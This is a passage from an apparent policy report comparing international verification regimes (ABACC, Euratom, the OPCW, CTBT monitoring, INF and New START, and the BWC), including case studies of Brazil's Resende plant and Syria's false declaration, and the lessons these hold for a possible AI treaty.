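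ABACC has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from institutions in Argentina and Brazil. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants, which makes the system a kind of party-on-party inspection with a joint secretariat. The national authorities continue to license plants and supervise operators. ABACC cannot fine a company or put it under new management, so it has to ask the government concerned to correct a problem. If either country seriously breaks the 1991 treaty, the other can suspend or end it. The IAEA would refer a case of non-compliance to the Security Council, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

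The Quadripartite Agreement provides for joint inspections (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*). At a Brazilian plant, the operator presents its records and nuclear material for inspection, with officials from Brazil's national authority present. Argentine inspectors from ABACC and inspectors from the IAEA carry out the usual checks together, often with shared instruments, but each agency reaches its own conclusion.

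### The panels at Resende

The arrangement's most public dispute came in 2004, over a new Brazilian enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio. The plant uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235. Arms Control Today (2004) reported that inspectors who arrived in April could watch uranium enter and leave, but Brazil would not let them see many of the centrifuge parts. Brazil had put panels about two metres high around the machines. It said it wanted to protect its own design from industrial competitors. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium.

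Brazil proposed showing the pipes and valves while keeping the centrifuges covered. Inspectors tried this on 19 October and returned in mid-November to check the plant's design information. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets. The plant opened in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

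The compromise is reasonable if inspectors can see every pipe that carries uranium into or out of the centrifuges. They can then compare what goes in with what comes out, without knowing how the centrifuges work. But they lose the chance to notice an extra connection behind a panel.

Some critics doubted Brazil's explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, from an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. It cited evidence that Brazil had help from Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer wanted at home for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. Brazil's science minister said the technology was "100 percent Brazilian". Even if the critics were right, that would show that Brazil had acquired the design improperly, not that it was diverting uranium.

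Agência Brasil's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004) reported that Brazil's foreign ministry cited the country's record under ABACC and IAEA safeguards. Despite ABACC's involvement, the IAEA still insisted on access that satisfied its own inspectors.

### What a middle layer adds

A neighbour's inspectors can have a stronger motive to inspect carefully than international civil servants. Argentina, for example, would be among the first countries threatened by a Brazilian bomb. Its inspectors are also familiar with similar plants at home. Mutual inspection also lets each country see the other's programme directly instead of relying on IAEA reports.

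But neighbours can also share interests against outsiders. By 2011 neither Argentina nor Brazil had accepted the Additional Protocol on undeclared activities. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agreed to accept a regional arrangement like theirs as a temporary substitute for the protocol when its members sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. This is a generous reading of what ABACC does, because mutual inspection of declared material is not a search for hidden plants. Two governments that both dislike a demand from the IAEA can also use their regional agency as a reason to refuse it.

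Euratom has a different conflict of interest, since its founders also wanted it to develop Europe's nuclear industry. The Sellafield warning suggests that it will act against that industry, though a warning was a weak test. The record before 1992 shows that two inspectorates can duplicate each other's work for years, even under an agreement to avoid it. They reduced costs when they divided individual tasks between them.

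ABACC probably did not create the trust between Argentina and Brazil, because mutual inspections began more than a decade after the first steps towards reconciliation, and after Brazil had abandoned its weapons programme. It is therefore weak evidence that rivals still racing each other, as the United States and China are in AI, could start with mutual inspection. ABACC probably did make the new relationship harder to reverse, and it has kept working under presidents who openly disliked each other.

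### Britain leaves Euratom

Britain moved nuclear safeguards work from a regional body to a national one, the reverse of what Argentina and Brazil had done. When it left the EU it also left Euratom, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had to take over the work. Mina Golshan, who led the project, told Parliament in October 2017 that Euratom membership had made it unnecessary to build "capacity and resilience in this area", according to Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (First sitting)* (2017). By then, ONR had recruited four specialists and needed another 10 to 12 inspectors as a first step.

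BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), the business ministry's impact assessment, estimated that the transition to the new system would cost about £28 million. After that, ONR would need £8.6–10.5 million a year and 30 to 35 staff, while Britain would save only £3.3–4.9 million a year in contributions to Euratom's safeguards. A shared inspectorate spreads the cost of computers, laboratories and specialists over many countries, but Britain now had to pay for its own.

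Golshan also saw an advantage in the change. She told peers in the House of Lords EU Committee's *The Office for Nuclear Regulation’s Brexit preparedness* (2018) that ONR already regulated nuclear safety and security, so it had information about British plants that Euratom could not use. ONR therefore wanted a system equivalent to Euratom's, not a copy. It missed a deadline for buying its reporting software but had a transition period to finish the work, and it took over from Euratom at 11 pm on 31 December 2020 (ONR, 2020).

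The energy ministry's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (DESNZ, 2023) found that Britain had met its international obligations and that the IAEA could still reach its conclusions. In a survey for the review, 55 per cent of respondents called the system "moderately successful" at matching Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, and 33 per cent called it "very successful". All the survey's percentages look like ninths, so there may have been only nine respondents. They came from the companies under inspection and ONR itself. Companies complained about a new requirement to write detailed accounting plans. Most of those that gave a figure had spent £400,000 to £900,000 on the new rules in two and a half years.

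Inspectors now visit British nuclear sites far less often. Euratom carried out about 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, taking some 1,000 person-days, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). In 2025 ONR carried out 20 and the IAEA 31, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. The counts are not directly comparable, because Sellafield has since stopped reprocessing fuel and some ONR inspections examine a company's whole accounting system. ONR also checked more than 1,000 accounting reports, containing about 500,000 lines of data. Euratom's own effort in Britain had already fallen by 2014, from almost 2,500 days in 1992 (Hansard, *Nuclear Safety*, 1996).

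Britain also lost some independent checking when it left Euratom. The 2017 factsheet had called it a "fundamental principle" that verification should be done by international inspectorates, independent of the country being inspected. The IAEA's 31 inspections in Britain in 2025 covered four facilities. At most other civil sites, British officials are now the only routine inspectors. Other states may not mind much, because Britain is allowed nuclear weapons and already has them. Germany has promised not to make nuclear weapons, so if it left Euratom, the IAEA would have to inspect its plants without Euratom's help.

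## Chemical weapons inspections and national authorities

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons completely. Each of its 193 members has to run a national authority that deals directly with the OPCW, as there is no regional inspectorate like Euratom. Eight members declared that they had chemical weapons, and one of them asked the OPCW to keep its name secret. The declared stockpiles came to more than 70,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, according to the OPCW (2025). Most inspections now take place at commercial chemical plants.

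### An ink factory and its inspectors

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used to make ink, and it is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Act, a British company whose factory used 12 tonnes of it in 2024 would have had to report this to Britain's national authority, an office in the energy ministry, DESNZ. The office adds each company's figure to those from other companies and sends the OPCW a national declaration. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. That September it sent another, covering what plants of this kind expected to do in 2026.

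The OPCW relies on declarations from member states to know which factories exist. If a company or ministry leaves a factory out, inspectors will probably never go there. Trade figures offer a partial check, because the exporting and importing countries both report shipments of the listed chemicals. A mismatch can point to a missing declaration, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, so the two countries counted it in different years.

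The OPCW chooses among plants of this kind partly by how dangerous the chemical is and what the plant does with it. It must notify the national authority at least 48 hours before its team reaches the factory. Officials then tell the company about the inspection, meet the inspectors at the airport, check their equipment and take them to the site. In its guide to industry inspections, India's National Authority encourages escort officers to study the OPCW's handbook on declarations.

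At the factory, managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and take samples to look for chemicals that the company did not declare. They want to know whether the 12 tonnes went into ink, and whether anyone has made mustard gas or another banned agent there. They have at most 96 hours. Before leaving the country, they review their preliminary findings with the officials, and the government can add its comments to the final report.

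The escorts must secure the access Britain promised the inspectors while protecting the company's trade secrets. If the company refused entry, British officials would have to enforce the law. India's National Authority says that refusing or delaying an inspection is an offence under an act of 2000. It counted 383 industry inspections in the country up to June 2024.

### Weaker checks where civilian use is greater

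The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are as weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, except plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

The table lists the convention's yearly thresholds and the number of inspections in 2025, from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The last column is calculated from the organisation's annual report for 2024.

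| Category | Examples | Declare above | Inspect above | Inspections, 2025 | Inspector-days per inspection, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | All declared facilities | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 49 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 130 | 8 |

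The Schedule 2 thresholds depend on the chemical. For thiodiglycol they are one tonne for declaration and ten tonnes for inspection, so the ink factory is just large enough for a routine inspection. In the last row, the lower threshold applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons.

Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. The OPCW can keep monitoring instruments at the facilities that make them. At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors have to take samples. At Schedule 3 plants and those in the last category, sampling is optional, the government gets five days' notice, and inspectors normally have 24 hours on site. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year across these two groups.

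Industry uses huge quantities of phosgene to make plastics, and inspecting every phosgene plant as strictly as a sarin laboratory would be expensive and intrusive. But the amount of civilian use is a poor guide to how easily someone could misuse a plant. A small, flexible factory that makes a different pesticide every month may be easier to convert to making nerve agent than a giant plant that can make only phosgene. The small factory might have no scheduled chemicals, which would put it in the category with the weakest checks.

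Close to 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to routine inspection, and more than 4,000 of them are in the last category. With 130 inspections a year, a plant in that category has roughly a 3 per cent chance of a visit in any one year. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, if every plant is equally likely to be chosen each time, though the real odds vary by plant and country. That might be enough to deter a company worried about its reputation.

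The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, but only 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. India, which itself often hosts inspections, called for a return to 241 in its budget statement, *Agenda Item 13* (2025). The members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). In March 2026, the Director-General warned that even 210 might not be feasible because of poor security and rising travel costs.

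The organisation has a budget of about €83 million for 2026, of which €33 million is for verification. Its roughly 100 inspectors spent 3,530 inspector-days on missions in 2024, or about 35 days each. They spend the rest of their time on work such as preparation, travel, reports and training.

### How many states have the laws they promised

By 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 166 of its 193 members had reported passing some of the legislation that Article VII requires, but only 130 had laws covering all of what the OPCW calls the "initial measures" (OPCW, 2025). The number reporting any legislation had risen by only two since the year before.

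Many of the other 63 states have little chemical industry, and all 200 inspections in 2025 took place in just 39 countries, so the missing laws matter less for routine inspections than for preventing smuggling and terrorism. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. It had made the sarin itself, which no Japanese law specifically banned at the time. International inspectors are unlikely to find a group like this, so a country needs police who can act before an attack.

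A national law can also be applied to conduct that the treaty was probably not meant to cover. American prosecutors used the US law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction because it did not think Congress had meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

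### American limits on inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gave the US government the powers it needed to carry out the convention, but it also limited what OPCW inspectors can do in the United States.

American law lets the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception and forbids reservations to its articles. It lets a government protect secrets during an inspection, for instance by covering equipment, but not turn the inspectors away. No president is known to have used the power to refuse, but the most sensitive inspections in the United States still depend on the President's consent.

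The Act also bars samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. The OPCW normally uses approved laboratories in different countries, so that other states don't have to trust the inspected state's chemists. With American samples, they would have to, unless the inspectors could settle the question with the equipment they had brought. If every country had the same rule, off-site analysis would be much less convincing when a government was under suspicion.

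Finally, if a company refuses entry, US officials need a warrant. For a routine inspection they can get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause, so a judge may want to see evidence that the accusing state would rather keep secret. This limit fits the convention better than the other two because the convention's rules on challenge inspections allow for a state's constitutional obligations on searches. The United States could hardly have ratified a treaty that overrode the Fourth Amendment.

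American companies did not begin submitting declarations until 2000, three years after the convention took effect, because the law and the regulations were late. During those years, inspectors visited chemical plants in other countries but not in the United States.

The American limits matter for an AI treaty modelled on the OPCW because the United States would probably have many of the most important sites.

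### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but Article IX lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including military bases. The accused state has no right to refuse.

The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council, which has 41 member governments. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both have seats, 31 of the remaining 39 members would have to agree. This is a strong form of the "red light" rule, since a few friendly governments could not block the inspection of a state that was cheating.

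The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The two sides then negotiate the perimeter of the site, and the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving it while they talk. The state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. They then have 84 hours to inspect the site under *managed access*, which allows the state to cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The state must still make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in some other way.

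No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still trains for them, and its Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 included a report on the staff's readiness to conduct one (OPCW, 2025).

The accuser takes most of the political risk. The accused government may be able to empty a small laboratory in five days, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can say that the OPCW has cleared it. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and can expect a challenge in return. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. No government has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, so the first request would look extraordinary, which makes every government more reluctant to make it.

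Governments have found milder alternatives. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but did not demand access to a Russian site. Instead, it asked the OPCW for a technical visit to test samples from Salisbury. Ukraine has had three such visits, which confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. The convention bans the use of riot control agents such as CS as a method of warfare. The visits could identify the substance, but the OPCW has no standing authority to identify who used it.

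The OPCW's secretariat cannot open a case by itself. Under the convention, it can pursue a suspicion only if a government openly raises it. When asked to deal with allegations from Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes and with a deal between the United States and Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and related chemicals. Other countries helped ship the chemicals out and destroy them during a civil war, and by early 2016 the OPCW had verified that the entire declared stockpile was destroyed.

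Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews and eventually identified 26 unresolved issues. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly without resolving most of them. It could also keep experts out, and from 2021 it refused a visa to the team's leading technical specialist. A challenge inspection would have added little at first, because the Council's special decision of 2013 already let inspectors visit undeclared sites that other states named.

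Meanwhile the attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. The convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but chlorine is on none of its schedules because it has many ordinary uses, including water treatment. Routine factory inspections could not have prevented the chlorine attacks.

A separate Fact-Finding Mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no authority to identify who had used them. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW did that from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let the organisation identify those responsible in Syria, and it formed an Investigation and Identification Team. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights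 at chemical weapons watchdog*.

Attribution took a long time. The team's fifth report, about an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, came out in January 2026, over a year after Assad lost power. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people.

The OPCW's own penalty was mild. In April 2021 its members took away Syria's right to vote, to sit on the Executive Council and to hold office. It was the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The suspension was to last until Syria had completed a list of corrective steps, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). It did not make Assad complete them, and the Council later described "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the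 OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision on how to destroy what was left.

### After Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They learned of more than 100 places that might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of them and collected about 6,000 documents. Syrian officials also handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Only 7 of the 26 issues had been resolved, and Syria said it had neither the money nor the expertise to finish the job alone.

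A case in Syria shows how much inspectors depend on a national authority even when the government supports their work. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrians to leave them in place, but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, but the next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors found parts that might have come from gas cylinders.

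Syria's new national authority was about three months old at the time. It promised an investigation, and it may have had no control over what soldiers did at the base. But the OPCW lost evidence that could have helped it establish what Assad had hidden.

Cooperation has produced results that a decade of pressure did not. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

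The Council had restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar submitted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. DW reported that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". Restoring the rights was sensible, since the new government had not committed the violations and the inspectors needed its help. The decision was also political, because 19 of the issues had still been open four months earlier.

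Like Iraq's secret nuclear programme, Syria's hidden weapons became fully known only after a drastic political change. The inspectors were still useful before then, because they had correctly said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

### Seven years and out

The Syrian case has also lasted longer than the seven years that OPCW professional staff may normally serve under a policy the members adopted in 2003. An inspector who joined in 2013 to work on Syria's declaration would have had to leave by 2020, five years before the new government opened the sites. The members have allowed some exceptions, including the rehiring of former inspectors.

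The rule spreads jobs among more countries, stops a permanent bureaucracy from forming, and brings in people with recent industry experience. Some staff who leave return to their own governments, where a former inspector can be very useful to a national authority.

The seven-year limit on service causes a constant loss of experience. If every inspector stayed for the full seven years, a staff of 100 would still lose about 14 people a year, and more if some left early. Their replacements need training. Between the Council's meetings of October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors spent 984 days on courses, compared with 2,223 days on industry inspections in the whole of 2024. Not all of that training was for newcomers, but high turnover increases the need for it.

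Some of the lost knowledge is also becoming harder to replace. Inspectors used to learn about chemical weapons by watching countries destroy them. Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, a new recruit may spend seven years visiting ordinary factories and leave without seeing a chemical weapon. A government with a secret programme, by contrast, can keep the same experts for decades.

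## Test-ban, missile and biological weapons treaties, where states judge compliance themselves

The OPCW could publicly blame Assad's forces for chemical attacks because its members had voted to let it assign blame. Under the treaties on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, governments judge compliance themselves. The test-ban treaty has a worldwide monitoring network, but each state decides for itself whether an event the network recorded was a nuclear test. The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

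### Listening for nuclear explosions

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no technical expert had produced either figure. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The negotiators never settled the difference, and the treaty signed that summer left underground tests legal.

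The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, is building a monitoring system of 337 facilities and had certified 307 of them by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations detect shock waves in the ground, and underwater sensors cover the oceans. Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

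Most of the people who run these stations do not work for the CTBTO. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) puts the network under the authority of the organisation's secretariat but leaves the host states to own and operate the facilities. The CTBTO pays the running costs of most of them. Data from every station go to Vienna, and any member state can get them from there, both raw and analysed. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps its inspectors' findings confidential.

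North Korea's largest test, on 3 September 2017, shows how quickly test-ban monitoring works. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), computers detected the event from the signals of 36 seismic stations. Member states had the data immediately and a first automatic analysis about an hour later, with improved versions after four and six hours. Analysts then reviewed the signals and, on 5 September, issued a bulletin that drew on 131 seismic stations. It placed the event within an area of 109 square kilometres around North Korea's test site.

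The analysts said it was a man-made explosion but did not say it was nuclear. Only radioactivity could confirm that, and the network never detected any from this test. In any case, the decision belongs to the member states, whose own scientists study the readings at national data centres. Countries with good seismologists and satellites can add their own information, while poorer ones may have little beyond the bulletin.

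The missing radioactivity hardly mattered in 2017, because North Korea had announced the test. The network has detected all six North Korean tests, starting in 2006, when it was 60 per cent complete. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports that two weeks after that first test, a station 7,500 km away in Yellowknife, Canada, detected radioactive xenon from it. After the 2013 test, the network detected xenon only after about 55 days. Xenon-133 loses half its activity roughly every five days, so by then less than a thousandth of the original amount remained. The CTBTO lists no such confirmation for the other four tests.

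### Thirty votes for an inspection

If the network recorded an explosion that nobody admitted to, the treaty would let any member request an on-site inspection. The request could rest on the network's data, the member's national technical means, or both. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council would have to decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval would require at least 30 of its 51 members. The inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. They could drill for radioactive debris if a majority of the Council agreed.

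This is a demanding "green light" rule, because an inspection needs enough votes in favor to go ahead. The accuser and the accused have no vote, so if both had seats, 20 of the other 49 members could block the inspection just by abstaining. A powerful country could probably find 20 governments that would rather not take sides. At the OPCW, by contrast, 31 governments have to vote against a challenge inspection to stop it.

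The inspection rules have never applied, however, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only when all 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, followed in July, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026).

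The CTBTO therefore works on a provisional basis. It has a monitoring network but no right to inspect, and states send it data though no treaty in force obliges them to. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons trial near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and released radioactivity. Over the next few days four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. The accident was not a nuclear test, but it showed that a government can turn off its stations when other countries most want the readings.

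### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the official who made the accusation, said China had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. In October 2025 President Trump had said the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

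Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said on the day of the accusation that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in western China (coordinates in CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

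Decoupling makes the problem much worse. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that setting off an explosion in a rock cavity could reduce its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test could then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small at an old test site, where they can compare the signal with records of earlier tests, but they may still be unable to tell what caused it.

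China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement in his country's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement was weaker support than he suggested, because the network cannot reliably identify explosions under 500 tonnes and so could not have ruled out a small, muffled test. Inspectors might have settled the matter in the summer of 2020, but by 2026 the aftershocks were long over and the short-lived gases had decayed.

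Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks the nuclear powers should not wait for the treaty to take effect. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he revives a proposal that Jill Hruby made in 2023, when she ran the US nuclear weapons agency. Under her proposal, the United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to one another's *subcritical* experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. This would be party-on-party inspection, which the United States and Russia already know well from their missile treaties.

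### Quotas, factory gates and open roofs

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers and then watched the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

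A quota lets a state inspect without making an accusation. An American team using one of its visits did not have to state a suspicion, reveal intelligence or win a vote. That is probably why the two governments used their inspections freely, while no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Occasional visits are less useful at a factory, which could build and ship a banned missile between visits, so the INF Treaty put resident inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna. When INF monitoring ended in 2001, Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, dropped the resident inspectors. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant, and every missile had a unique identification number that inspectors could check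 later at a base.

Both countries also watched each other from space. Since 1972, their main nuclear arms treaties have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or to deliberately hide weapons from them. Without such a rule, a government could jam a satellite or put a roof over a missile site without breaking the treaty. The INF Treaty went further and, for its first few years, let the United States require the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles outside within six hours. A satellite could then count the missiles and look for banned ones.

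Article IV of the CTBT forbids its members to interfere with one another's national technical means, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which took effect while the CTBT has not, has a similar rule. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with a clause of this kind would be novel. In their data, all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment came from bilateral treaties. The rule has mattered most between two countries that each have their own satellites, and a country with none benefits much less from it.

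### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. The two governments exchanged full figures for their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

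When an American team landed in Russia, it named the base it wanted to see, and the Russians had to stop moving missiles there. At a missile base, Russian officers told the team how many warheads each missile carried. The Americans chose one missile, and the Russians exposed its front end, with the warheads covered to conceal their design. The Americans then counted the objects under the covers.

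Checking one missile per visit can still expose widespread cheating. Suppose that a tenth of Russia's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, and that inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year. Their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Over two years it would be 88 per cent. A government that added warheads to only a few missiles would be much more likely to escape detection, though it would also gain much less.

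Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. Together they were allowed 36 inspections a year, or about 324 over the nine years before the pandemic, so they used nearly all of their quota.

Each treaty also had a joint commission, where diplomats and technical experts from the two countries met in private. The commissions settled practical details, but the INF Treaty ended after a dispute that its commission could not resolve.

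In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The right to carry out INF inspections had expired 13 years earlier. The commission met to discuss the accusation in 2016 and 2017. The United States would not reveal much of its intelligence, and Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia never accepted the American finding, although NATO governments did.

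### How New START inspections stopped

The last New START inspections took place in early 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause them because of COVID-19. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, and Russia refused. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Putin blamed American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. The joint commission had also stopped meeting.

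Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway. The State Department detected no Russian breakout from them, but said for three years in a row that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit, because satellites can be used to count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. A small excess would have made little military difference, but American officials could no longer find out whether there was one.

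New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up. Within hours of the expiry, the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would resume high-level military talks, which they had suspended in 2021. Trump called for a new and better treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) noted that nobody was negotiating one, and that for the first time in decades the two arsenals had no legally binding limits.

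### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, requires each member to ban biological weapons work on its own territory, and leaves the details of the law and its enforcement to the member. Britain passed its law in 1974, but the United States did not have a specific criminal law until 1990. Since 1987 members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects including high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks the reports, and many governments don't send one. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

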